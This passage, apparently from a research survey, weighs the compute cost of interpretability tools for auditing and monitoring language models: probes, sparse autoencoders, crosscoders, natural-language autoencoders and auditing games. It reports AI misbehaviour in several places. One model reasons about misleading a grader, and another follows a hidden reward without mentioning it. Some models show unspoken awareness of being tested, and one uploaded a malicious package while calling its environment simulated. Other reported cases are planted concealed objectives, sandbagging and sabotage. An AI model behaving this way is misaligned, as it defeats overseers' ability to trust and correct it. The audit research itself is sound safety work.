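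Madsen and colleagues then used fits from small diffusion models to predict the properties of Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters.

| Property | Improves mainly with | Predicted from compute | Predicted from size and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in detecting labelled concepts (lower is better) | Size | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Overlap between labelled and discovered concepts (lower is better) | Size | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
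| Share of each prediction that comes from concepts (higher is better) | Both | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Match between a concept's words and its label, from 1 to 5 (higher is better) | Tokens | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Three predictions were close. For overlap, the post reports only that Steerling-8B did better than predicted. That is true under the compute-only formula, but overlap was two and a half times as large as predicted by the joint formula, which the post promotes as more informative. The joint formula had explained 94% of the variation among the small models, so a good fit at small scale did not guarantee a good forecast.

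The smallest models may also exaggerate the trend. With a fixed concept library, the module makes up about 89% of a model whose main network has 10 million parameters, but only 4% of Steerling-8B. The researchers acknowledge that this imbalance distorts their estimates of how prediction loss scales, and it could affect the interpretability measures too.

These laws describe how well a built-in concept module works as the model grows. They do not describe how hard it is to reverse-engineer an ordinary model, which has no such module, so they do not settle the question for ordinary models. Even in Steerling-8B, the 0.88 share includes discovered concepts that nobody labelled in advance. A lab with a finished frontier model would need to train it further to adopt the approach.

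### What to test on a small model

Small models are well suited to testing the method. A lab can use one to check whether its code records the right activations, whether SAE training is stable, and whether a probe beats a simple baseline. For example, the bug that limited dictionary width in the low-precision experiments showed up on models with 2 and 3 billion parameters. Code that splits a model across many GPUs still needs a test at full size.

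A small model standing in for a large one also has to be large enough to have the ability being studied. Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question before reading the probe, and its wording changed AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B but by at most 0.06 on versions with 9 billion or more parameters. The anchor-based probe scored 0.68 on Llama 1B and 0.95 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, so a lab that tested only the small model might have abandoned a method that works on the larger one.

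The choice of layer does not always carry over from a small model to a large one. Wu and colleagues found that steering worked best at a relative depth of about 0.8 in Qwen3 models of all sizes up to 14 billion parameters. But *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), a study of 11 models, reports that the best depth for reading evaluation awareness changes with size. Probing every layer of the large model takes so little compute that a lab has no reason to choose the layer using the small one.

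A small model cannot show whether a particular frontier model is hiding something. The frontier model may have a motive that came from its own training or that depends on abilities the small model lacks. A lab can develop a probe for a known risk on the small model, then test it on labelled examples from the frontier model. But it has no labelled examples of an unknown motive, so it has to run open-ended tools such as NLAs or dictionaries on the frontier model itself.

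## Evidence across checkpoints and pipeline stages

A model changes throughout its development, so a lab also has to choose when to examine it. If the lab finds a fault early, it can still correct the training data, but other early findings may be out of date by the time training ends. Examining the finished model avoids outdated findings but leaves less time to fix anything.

A single forward pass can supply activations from many layers, but each checkpoint needs its own forward passes. Harvesting therefore takes a larger share of the compute when a lab covers many checkpoints than when it covers many layers. For the hypothetical 70-billion-parameter model, training a million-feature dictionary on one layer at each of 20 checkpoints would take 5.2 × 10²² FLOPs, or about 0.8% of pretraining compute. Harvesting would account for more than half of those FLOPs.

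### When features appear during pretraining

The most detailed record comes from Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints each. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* uses crosscoders trained on the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. These crosscoders learn a separate direction for each feature at every checkpoint, and training shrinks that direction towards zero length at checkpoints where the feature is absent. Plotting the length across checkpoints therefore shows when a feature appears and whether it lasts.

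Some of Pythia's features existed in its random starting weights and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Until then the model had mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Feature directions from before step 1,000 were almost at right angles to later ones, so a probe trained before that point would probably be useless afterwards. After step 1,000, the directions turned only slowly.

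Most features, once formed, were present at more than 60% of the sampled checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that appears at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 sampled checkpoints come from that step or later.

More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31 in a sample of 100. Features that respond to the previous token formed mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that recognise a repeated sequence formed mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

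The researchers used 32 checkpoints because compute and memory grow in proportion to the number. They took 20 of them from the first 10,000 steps, where they expected the fastest change. A lab can manage with far fewer if it first looks for the moments that matter. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, did this for three models with about a billion parameters each:

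1. They measured accuracy on a grammar test, mainly whether verbs agree with their subjects, at many checkpoints.
2. They compared the average middle-layer activations of every pair of checkpoints.
3. They picked four checkpoints per model, around the points where accuracy or activations changed sharply, and always included the final one.
4. They trained crosscoders with about 16,000 features on two or three of these checkpoints at a time.

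Training took roughly 6 hours on one A100 GPU for two checkpoints and 12 hours for three. Pythia-1B's grammar accuracy rose from near 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. Step 1,000 falls within that range, at about 2 billion tokens, so the two studies agree on the timing.

New features kept appearing in Pythia-1B after 4 billion tokens, the point at which accuracy alone would have suggested stopping. Those that appeared between then and the end of training, at 286 billion tokens, included one for prepositions and one for nouns formed from verbs. In BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, the final checkpoint shared many more features between languages than a checkpoint at 55 billion tokens with about the same test score. Checkpoints with similar scores can therefore differ internally, so examining the earlier one does not replace examining the later one.

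A model can also learn something before its outputs show it, because the matrix that turns the final activation into next-token scores is still changing during training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, gave Pythia-1B at step 1,000 the words "The keys to the cabinet", and the model scored "is" higher than "are". When they applied the matrix from the end of training to the same activation, "are" scored higher, so the activation already contained the information needed to favour the correct verb. In the Pythia models, the matrix reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining.

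To test the cause, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in how fast this matrix learned. Faster learning made the outputs catch up sooner, with little effect on the final loss. A lab that wants to know when a model learned a concept should therefore probe its activations as well as test its answers. The team's crosscoder for tracking the matrix needs only saved weights, not harvested activations.

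Other signals for choosing checkpoints take little compute. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tracked roughly how many dimensions a model's activations use across checkpoints, a measure that needs no labels or dictionary. They found the same sequence of three phases in OLMo and Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

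All this evidence comes from small models, and the feature studies mostly track grammar and simple text patterns, so they do not show when a feature for deception or biological misuse would form. They still suggest that a lab concerned with such risks should not use much interpretability compute on the first 1% of pretraining. Most features have not formed by then, and Bayazit and colleagues found the early ones particularly hard to interpret.

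### Reusing a probe after more training

To avoid labelling new examples each time, a lab would like to train a probe once and apply it to every later checkpoint.

A probe trained on one pretraining checkpoint can work well on later ones. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) describes probes that predict how well a model will do on benchmark questions. One probe, trained on OLMo3-7B at its 200k checkpoint, had an AUROC of 0.76 there and between 0.73 and 0.76 at the three later checkpoints tested. Its absolute predictions were less reliable. When the researchers added noise to the last checkpoint's weights, the model's average benchmark score fell from 0.50 to 0.29, but the probe predicted a fall from 0.52 to only 0.46.

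How well a probe transfers between a pretrained model and its post-trained version depends on which token it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tests this with probes for the authorship of a text. It measures the loss in d′, the distance between two groups of scores in standard deviations. Probes that read the tokens of the text had an average loss of at most 0.15 at any depth, although the loss was 0.54 at one layer of OLMo 2.

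At the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, probes did worse after post-training in four of six model families, even when they were newly trained on the post-trained model. The drop reached 0.90 for Gemma 3 4B on one set of texts. Retraining the probe therefore would not fix this, but moving it to an earlier token might.

Reinforcement learning has produced conflicting results. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) includes a preliminary test on models trained by reinforcement learning alone. The original probe's score changed by at most 0.002, but the activations had hardly changed either. Their cosine similarity to the original model's activations, where 1 means the same direction, averaged at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for distilled models, which learn from another model's outputs. Because the activations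 changed so little, the researchers draw no conclusion about whether probes still work after reinforcement learning.

In another run, reinforcement learning did affect the probe. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) follows a model while it trains on a coding reward. A probe trained on the base model and not retrained fell from 0.864 to 0.714, getting worse at every checkpoint. A probe retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792, so retraining recovered about half the loss. The remaining loss could mean that the information itself became harder to read, but the experiment does not rule out other causes.

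How much the model changed probably matters more than the name of the training stage. A lab can measure that change by running a few hundred prompts through both checkpoints and comparing the activations. It can also keep a labelled test set and score the old probe on it at each checkpoint. For the made-up model, running 2,000 texts of 500 tokens each through 20 checkpoints takes 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, about a thousandth of the compute needed to harvest activations for one dictionary and train it. Retraining the probe on the same activations adds almost no compute. Getting labels is harder. Labels that describe the prompts can be reused, but if the examples are the model's own answers, somebody has to collect and label new ones.

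### Reusing a dictionary

Labs already reuse dictionaries across versions of a model. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI trained one SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. It then applied that SAE to chats with several post-trained versions to study how training on a narrow set of bad examples can make a model misbehave more widely.

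Researchers usually check an SAE by measuring how much prediction loss rises when a model runs on the SAE's reconstructions. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), an SAE trained on the Gemma-2-2B base model raised prediction loss by 0.863 on that model and by 0.886 on the chat version. The gap is small, but the test used ordinary web text, where the two models probably differ least.

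A more specific test found a larger gap, in a direction that matters for safety. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) took the public Gemma SAEs for five middle layers and trained them further on chat data. The updated SAEs and the originals had similar average prediction losses, but the updated ones rebuilt the direction that controls refusal more accurately. Their reconstruction had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true direction, compared with 0.86 for the originals. Squaring these figures gives the largest share of the direction each could capture, 96% and 74%.

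This is one direction in one model family, though it fits the earlier finding that SAEs trained only on pretraining text generally lack a good feature for refusal. *Tracking Universal Features Through Fine-Tuning and Model Merging* (2024) found that, in very small models, features after fine-tuning matched the originals less closely than one would expect between two separate models trained in the same way on the same data.

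Updating a dictionary takes less compute than training a new one because it can use less text. For one layer of the made-up model, an update on 1 billion tokens would take 2.6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, while training a new dictionary on 10 billion would take 2.6 × 10²¹. How much text an update needs is less clear, and probably depends on how rare the new behaviour is. A sensible routine is to use the base dictionary for a first look, then test it on a few directions the lab already has from probes, and update it if it reconstructs them badly.

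Also, a dictionary trained before fine-tuning has no feature for a concept that fine-tuning introduced, so reusing it can miss that concept. The dictionary may represent the concept as a mixture of old features, or leave it in the part of the activation that it fails to reconstruct.

### Comparing two checkpoints

Model diffing addresses this blind spot by looking directly for what changed between two versions of a model. One method is to fine-tune an existing SAE along with the model, as Bricken and colleagues did. Another is to train a crosscoder on both versions at once. Each feature then has a direction d₁ in the old version and d₂ in the new one, and a simple ratio sorts the features:

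r = |d₂| / (|d₁| + |d₂|)

Here |d| is the length of the direction. A value near 0 means the feature belongs to the old version, near 0.5 means both versions share it, and near 1 means it is new.

As with a crosscoder across layers, this method reduces labelling work but not training compute. If 2% of a million features changed, the lab has 20,000 to label instead of a million. It is better suited to fine-tuning, which changes a limited part of what the model does, than to early pretraining, when nearly everything changes.

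A specific question shortens the list further. *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns* (2025) compared a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 with its base model at a single layer to learn what leads the model to write "wait", a word that often comes before it reconsiders its reasoning. The researchers estimated each feature's effect on that word, then used steering to test the features with strong effects.

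Crosscoders can make a feature look new in the chat model when the base model already represents the same concept. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways this can happen. The penalty on feature strength can shrink the feature's base-model direction to zero length even though the feature helps reconstruct that model's activations, or the base model may represent the concept through a different combination of features. The paper tests an apparently new feature by computing the multiple of its chat-model direction that would best help reconstruct the base model's activations. If that multiple is close to zero, the feature is new.

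Length is also weak evidence of whether a model uses a feature. Bayazit and colleagues therefore estimated, at each checkpoint, how much removing each feature would affect the model's choice of the correct verb. In Pythia-1B, a feature for the word "man" had 52% of its total effect at 1 billion tokens, 1% at 4 billion and 46% at 286 billion. Comparing only the first and last of these checkpoints would have made the feature look stable.

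A more basic limit of diffing is that it will not show a problem both versions share. A lab that compares a model before and after reinforcement learning may miss a motive that came from pretraining, so it still needs some examination of the finished model alone.

### Faults traced during training

Most published cases of a lab using these tools on its own models during development come from Anthropic, which chose what to publish. These accounts show what the tools can contribute at each stage, but not how often using them is worth the effort, because none gives the hours spent or lists the checks that found nothing.

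The clearest benefit came from early checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took five transcripts, each with a different language, and counted how often the NLA explanations named that language. Mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so the NLA was not naming languages at random.

In one transcript, the explanations referred to Russian before the prompt mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They suspected that training had taught the model to look for subtle signs of a user's native language. They later found the half-translated training examples they had predicted.

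The NLA gave the researchers the idea that the model was guessing at a native language, and without that idea a search of the fine-tuning data would have had no obvious target. The evidence for the cause is that the data matched the prediction, and the researchers do not report training a model without those examples. A finding like this is most useful while training continues, when developers can still remove the faulty data.

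Opus 4.6 also had a fault the researchers call answer thrashing, in which it would work out that an answer was 24, for example, but keep writing 48. The researchers already suspected that the model had memorised maths problems with wrong answers, and they used NLAs to investigate. Testing an existing suspicion in this way may need fewer transcripts than an open search.

The pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview included transcripts from training. In one of them, the NLA text described the "No_macro_used" variable as a way to mislead a grader. This case matters for choosing which stage to examine because the behaviour arose where the model was earning rewards, and a lab that examined only ordinary chats with the finished model might never see it. However, the published account describes no resulting change to the training, and a single transcript cannot show how common the reasoning was.

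Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested a similar behaviour in Opus 4.6. They asked for a random odd number, but included a line of code in the instructions that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA explanations did. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in an explanation, turned the edited text back into an activation, and used the difference to steer the model. This produced more odd answers than steering in a random direction. The steering result is better evidence than the explanations alone, but the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

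### Tests before release and investigations after incidents

Shortly before release, the most useful question may be whether the lab's tests can be trusted. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. In its plain-language account of the NLA work, Anthropic reports signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of coding tests that checked for destructive actions, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming tasks, and under 1% for real conversations on claude.ai.

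These percentages are useful for comparison but do not measure how strongly the model suspected a test. The researchers counted a transcript as aware if a grader flagged any one of 50 sampled explanations. If the grader wrongly flagged one explanation in a thousand, and its errors were independent, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by mistake. In practice, 2 of 50 internal coding transcripts counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. More than 5% of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model's writing never mentioned a test.

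The researchers also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them sound more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several differences were within the noise. A lab can therefore use the measure to improve a test before relying on the result. According to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*, Mythos Preview apparently shows even more evaluation awareness than Opus 4.6, which makes this check more important for newer models.

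Once a lab has an NLA, this check takes little compute. Explaining 50 tokens in each of 50 transcripts from 16 evaluations would produce about 20 million tokens, which takes 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs for the made-up model. Training the NLA takes most of the compute, so a lab that builds one for early checkpoints has a good reason to reuse it before release, if it still works on the later model.

Such evidence can be much less certain, as it was in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents. During evaluations, Claude models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, while repeatedly writing that the internet was simulated. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model's internal state matched what it wrote.

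To find the relevant transcripts, Anthropic's widest search scanned about 481 million for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million flagged. This turned up the same four incidents Anthropic already knew about. To examine the models' internals, investigators concentrated on the incident transcripts and the models' answers to questions inserted into them. Ordinary text searches covered a volume of transcripts that would have taken far too much compute to process with an NLA.

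Mythos 5 described the environment as simulated in 234 of its actions, but in 44 of these (19%), the NLA text described it as real. The analysis also used a lens that measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. In sentences that called the environment simulated, the lens showed words of doubt such as "probably" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control.

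Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own and says they only weakly suggest that the model's statements did not reflect its internal state. NLA text can contain made-up details, and some of it has an innocent explanation. For example, "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe the argument the model is writing.

A test on an unreleased research model had a better control. Investigators asked the model whether it would proceed if it knew its target was real. In 210 answers, the model said it would not, yet carried on with the task. Ten of these showed repeated signs of rationalisation in the NLA text. Answers in which the model accepted that the target was real and stopped showed no reliable signs of it. The contrast is informative, but it is based on only ten answers.

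Most of the conclusions about Mythos 5 came from methods that do not read activations. When investigators showed other copies of the model each piece of evidence separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly made that judgment in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic trusts the interpretability results less than the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have more experience with the latter.

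Anthropic looked back through training for a cause but found no single root cause. It ran 60 simulated tests on early, middle and late checkpoints from the reinforcement learning of two newer models, and scored biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10. The average score fell from about 4.4 to 1.7 for Claude Opus 5 and stayed below 2 for Claude Mythos 5.1. In training transcripts from Mythos 5 itself, milder forms of biased reasoning fell from 3.4% of episodes early in the run to 2.0% late in the run.

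Nobody at Anthropic had followed this behaviour closely during training, so the comparison was possible only because the company had kept the checkpoints and transcripts.

The audits before release had given no warning of misalignment this severe. Anthropic's tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Anthropic has since added one. More interpretability compute at that stage would probably not have helped, because an NLA can explain only the transcripts that a lab's tests produce.

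## Experiments with planted problems: which tools find them

Auditors of a real model may find problems, but they can't tell how many they missed, so they can't easily judge which tools are worth using. In an auditing game, one group of researchers trains a problem into a model and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is. Because the organisers know what the problem is, they can repeat the investigation with different tools and count how often each one succeeds.

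People can play each game only once, since they know the answer afterwards. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) adds that recruiting enough expert auditors for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible. Most later experiments therefore use agents based on language models, which can start afresh repeatedly.

### The reward-model game

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The target is the version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that does whatever it believes a reward model will score highly. The invented documents in its training described 52 supposed biases of reward models, some of them harmful, such as an aversion to recommending that users see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, auditors have to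 do more than list the model's odd habits; they have to discover that it knows it is exploiting errors in reward models.

Three of the four human teams succeeded. Anthropic later gave the same game to an investigator agent, which won 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and semantic search, which finds training data by meaning, mattered most for winning. Anthropic used this game to develop the agent, so its win rates may be higher than on a new problem.

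In this period, agents could win with an SAE trained on text that included the invented documents, but they failed with one trained on text without them. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a complicated way to search the training data.

In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed this advantage by training both an NLA and an SAE on generic text that included none of the invented documents. They chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator because it had not learned about the original game. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the final reports using a rubric the researchers had tuned against 22 hand-graded reports.

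Without access to the training data, agents with NLAs found the motive in 12% to 15% of runs, according to Anthropic. Agents without NLAs found it in less than 3%, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the answer, and read that this was a known reward-model bias. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

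The NLA began as a copy of the target model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented documents. A lab auditing its own model would have the same advantage, but it would not know in advance which layer to read. The researchers did know, and the NLA would probably have missed the motive otherwise.

Even with this help, at least 85% of runs failed. If runs were independent, ten of them would have a 72% to 80% chance of producing at least one correct report, but the lab would still have to work out which reports were correct.

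### When investigators can search the training data

Access to the training data changes which tool is most useful. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents, they did well with search alone, and NLAs added nothing. The agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

Agents with access to all the training data did worse than those with only the pretraining data. They assumed the problem came from later training and mostly searched there. NLAs raised the success rate when agents had all the data, but SAEs did not reliably help in any setting. A real investigator would not know which part of the data to search, so the result for pretraining data alone probably overstates how well search would work in practice.

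The best tool therefore depends on what the investigator can already use. A developer that holds its own training data should set up good search first and reserve an NLA for behaviour that search can't explain. Outside auditors who have the model's weights but not its training data have more reason to spend compute on an NLA. Even with a complete index, search can miss a motive that came from rewards during reinforcement learning, because there may be no document that describes it.

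How much a tool helps also depends on the question. NLAs mainly helped agents connect an odd habit they had already seen to the motive behind it. They did not significantly increase the number of odd habits agents found.

An NLA is easier to justify if it serves several audits. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied public NLAs for four open models to fine-tuned versions of those models, including 20 versions of each that conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's activation at the same token, then had the NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the models. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model did not have to generate any text.

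Reuse after light fine-tuning caused little loss in three of the four models, but reconstruction became noticeably worse in the largest, which matters to a lab with a frontier model. In a separate test on models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, NLAs did better than a method that used only the models' outputs but worse than the best methods for comparing two models.

### AuditBench: behavioural and internal tools

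Finding out which tools work best in general takes more than one planted motive. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared tools on 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering every user, inventing citations, or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on chats that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it.

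They also trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used only examples of answers that revealed nothing. Another method, KTO, also used confessions as examples of what to avoid, and the models trained with it confessed less often.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers ran each set-up 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 runs.

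| Extra tool | What it does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Has the model continue raw text outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Has the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Supplies the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Petri transcripts | Supplies another agent's test conversations with the model | 30.9% |
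| Honesty steering | Shifts the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means a second language model wrote a varied set of prompts for the tool. Without scaffolding, the three tools did no better than ordinary chat. None of them reads activations, so a lab could adopt them without using any interpretability compute.

The tools that read or change activations (an SAE, a lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering) helped only on the easiest models. The next table gives their average effect on the success rate, compared with ordinary chat.

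| Behaviour planted with | Trained against confessing with | Effect of internal tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | +6.7 points |
| Chats | SFT | +0.9 points |
| Documents | KTO | −3.5 points |
| Chats | KTO | −3.8 points |

The last row is the most worrying for a lab, because a capable model with something to hide might also be good at not confessing. No tool of either kind improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the models in that row, so adding more tools would not have solved the problem.

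Some tools had large effects on particular behaviours that the averages don't show. When scepticism towards AI regulation was planted with documents, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with the SAE, 14 with the activation oracle, and 15 each with scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. No internal tool helped the agent find another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. With scaffolded user sampling, the agent found it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the SFT models, because the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

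Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents often failed to use good evidence. In a model that cheats on impossible coding problems by writing in the expected test results, the SAE found features for the format of programming contests, but the agents then asked general coding questions and missed the cheating. Honesty steering made models confess to faults they did not have, which led agents to pursue false leads. A lab that buys an internal tool should therefore also pay for people or stronger agents to test what it suggests. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, is a small model from 2025, and a more capable one might make better use of the same evidence.

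Some audits may also fail because the target model seldom shows its planted behaviour. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, a November 2026 paper, screened 13 AuditBench models against Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than Qwen3-14B did.

### Sparse autoencoders against probes

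Auditing games test whether a tool can find an unknown problem. When a lab already knows what it is looking for, it can compare tools more simply by measuring how accurately they classify labelled examples. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published such a comparison in March 2025, in which they tried to detect harmful intent in users' requests from the activations of Gemma 2 9B.

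The researchers trained classifiers on 4,046 requests, some harmful and some harmless, and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets. The training set included four jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, and the shifted test set used two different ones. Some harmless test requests contained harmful text but asked only for something innocent, such as repeating it in capitals. The researchers expected SAEs to perform better under this shift, since a classifier built on a few meaningful features should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns.

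An ordinary linear probe held up better on shifted data than classifiers built on SAE features. The probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single SAE feature could fit even the training set. Classifiers that used about 20 features did well on familiar data but distinctly worse on the shifted data. Training the SAEs further on chats closed only about half the gap.

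The SAE had discarded relevant information, which was part of the problem. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions lost less than 0.002 on familiar data but 0.048 on the shifted data. The team responded by deprioritizing basic SAE research, before the wider change of strategy described in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025).

The result also held beyond harmful intent. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested SAE-based classifiers on 113 tasks and found no consistent advantage over simple baselines. Smith and colleagues mention an exception, an Anthropic study in which SAEs did slightly better at detecting biology-related misuse when the classifier used each feature's highest value in the prompt.

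SAEs were useful for checking the data. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, which led the DeepMind team to notice that only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this before the final comparison, so the probe also benefited from the SAE. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets without SAEs.

### Discovery and detection

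Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these negative results concern the wrong kind of task, because the researchers in each test had named the concept in advance. They recommend SAEs for discovering unknown concepts and accept that other methods may be better for acting on known ones.

The auditing results support only part of this argument. An SAE helped agents discover the bias against regulation, but scaffolded prompting uncovered it nearly twice as often, and across AuditBench as a whole SAEs gave little benefit on any type of target. In the reward-model game, an SAE trained on generic text missed the motive that an NLA trained on the same kind of text could reveal. An SAE can reveal things that a probe cannot, but a lab choosing a discovery tool also has to compare it with prompting, data search and NLAs.

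Knowing what to look for does not guarantee that a probe will work, either. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, also from November 2026, trained a model to write a special marker when it recognised signs of a test, which gave the researchers a label for every response. Linear probes, the Jacobian lens and activation oracles could not reliably predict when the marker would appear. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found probes more informative than behavioural checks for spotting models that deliberately underperform, but harmless planted quirks set off false alarms.

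Marks, who led the original auditing game, objects that the division into known and unknown problems leaves out the most valuable case, in which a lab knows exactly what it fears but has no examples that isolate it. Marks put only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in finding problems that nobody anticipated, and most of the rest in cases like this one. For instance, a model that tells people what it believes and a model that tells them what they want to hear may give identical answers on all the data the lab can label. A probe trained on that data could learn either concept, so a lab should check that its labels separate the two before choosing a probe to save compute.

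### Whether planted problems are easier to find

Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of what a model represents. A problem that emerged gradually over a long training run might be more diffuse and harder to find. Some auditing games are also easy by design. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two harmless ones, but the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

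Planting a problem can also make a tool look worse than it is. *Pando* (2026) trains models to follow a hidden rule, for instance about whether to buy a car, and tests whether agents can predict the models' decisions. Every agent sees a model's answers, and some also see an internal tool's output for the same questions. The paper argues that a method that struggles in this simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a real audit.

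That argument assumes that planting the rule leaves the rest of the model intact. In *How to train your model organism* (a model organism is a model with a planted problem), Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found that it often did not. In 80 of the Pando models, chat quality had fallen to 86% of the original model's level, and the naturalness of written reasoning to 47%. The researchers trained new versions on pairs of better and worse answers, which restored much of both. A next-token lens improved most at finding the rule in the models whose general abilities had recovered most.

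The pattern reappeared in 19 models from a different collection, where the lens did better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). These correlations do not prove that the damage hid the rule. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), the source of that collection, matched how often the models showed their planted quirks and still found that interpretability tools' results depended strongly on the training method. A lab that tests tools on planted problems should therefore plant each problem in several ways and check that the model still behaves normally otherwise.

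### Comparing tools at equal compute

Few of these experiments give each tool the same compute. AuditBench limits how much the investigator writes, but not how much compute its tools use. Scaffolded tools run the target model on many extra prompts, and the activation oracle answers five queries at every token of 50 prompts. The SAE was a public one from Goodfire, so the comparison leaves out the compute used to train it. A lab with a new model would have to train its own SAE, which makes the case for starting with prompting stronger than the success rates alone suggest.

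The compute needed to train tools also limits what researchers can compare. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares a shared set of features with SAEs and crosscoders that must be fully retrained for every audited model. Because of the compute this requires, the direct comparison covers only three models.

In the reward-model game, a fairer test would give the agents without NLAs extra runs that use as much compute as training the NLA did. At a 3% success rate, five independent runs would find the motive about 14% of the time, as often as a single run with an NLA. Those five runs would probably take far less compute than training an NLA. However, 3% is an upper limit, and repeated runs may all miss the problem for the same reason. A lab can run this test on its own planted problems before it trains an NLA.

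## Measured monitors by risk domain

An auditor can spend a lot of compute on each transcript because it examines only a limited set. A monitor checks every exchange a model has with its users, or every task the model attempts in training, so whether a lab can run it depends largely on how much compute it uses per token. NLAs take far too much compute to run at that volume. The monitors that labs run on all their traffic are mostly probes, language models or a combination of the two.

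### What a probe adds to the bill

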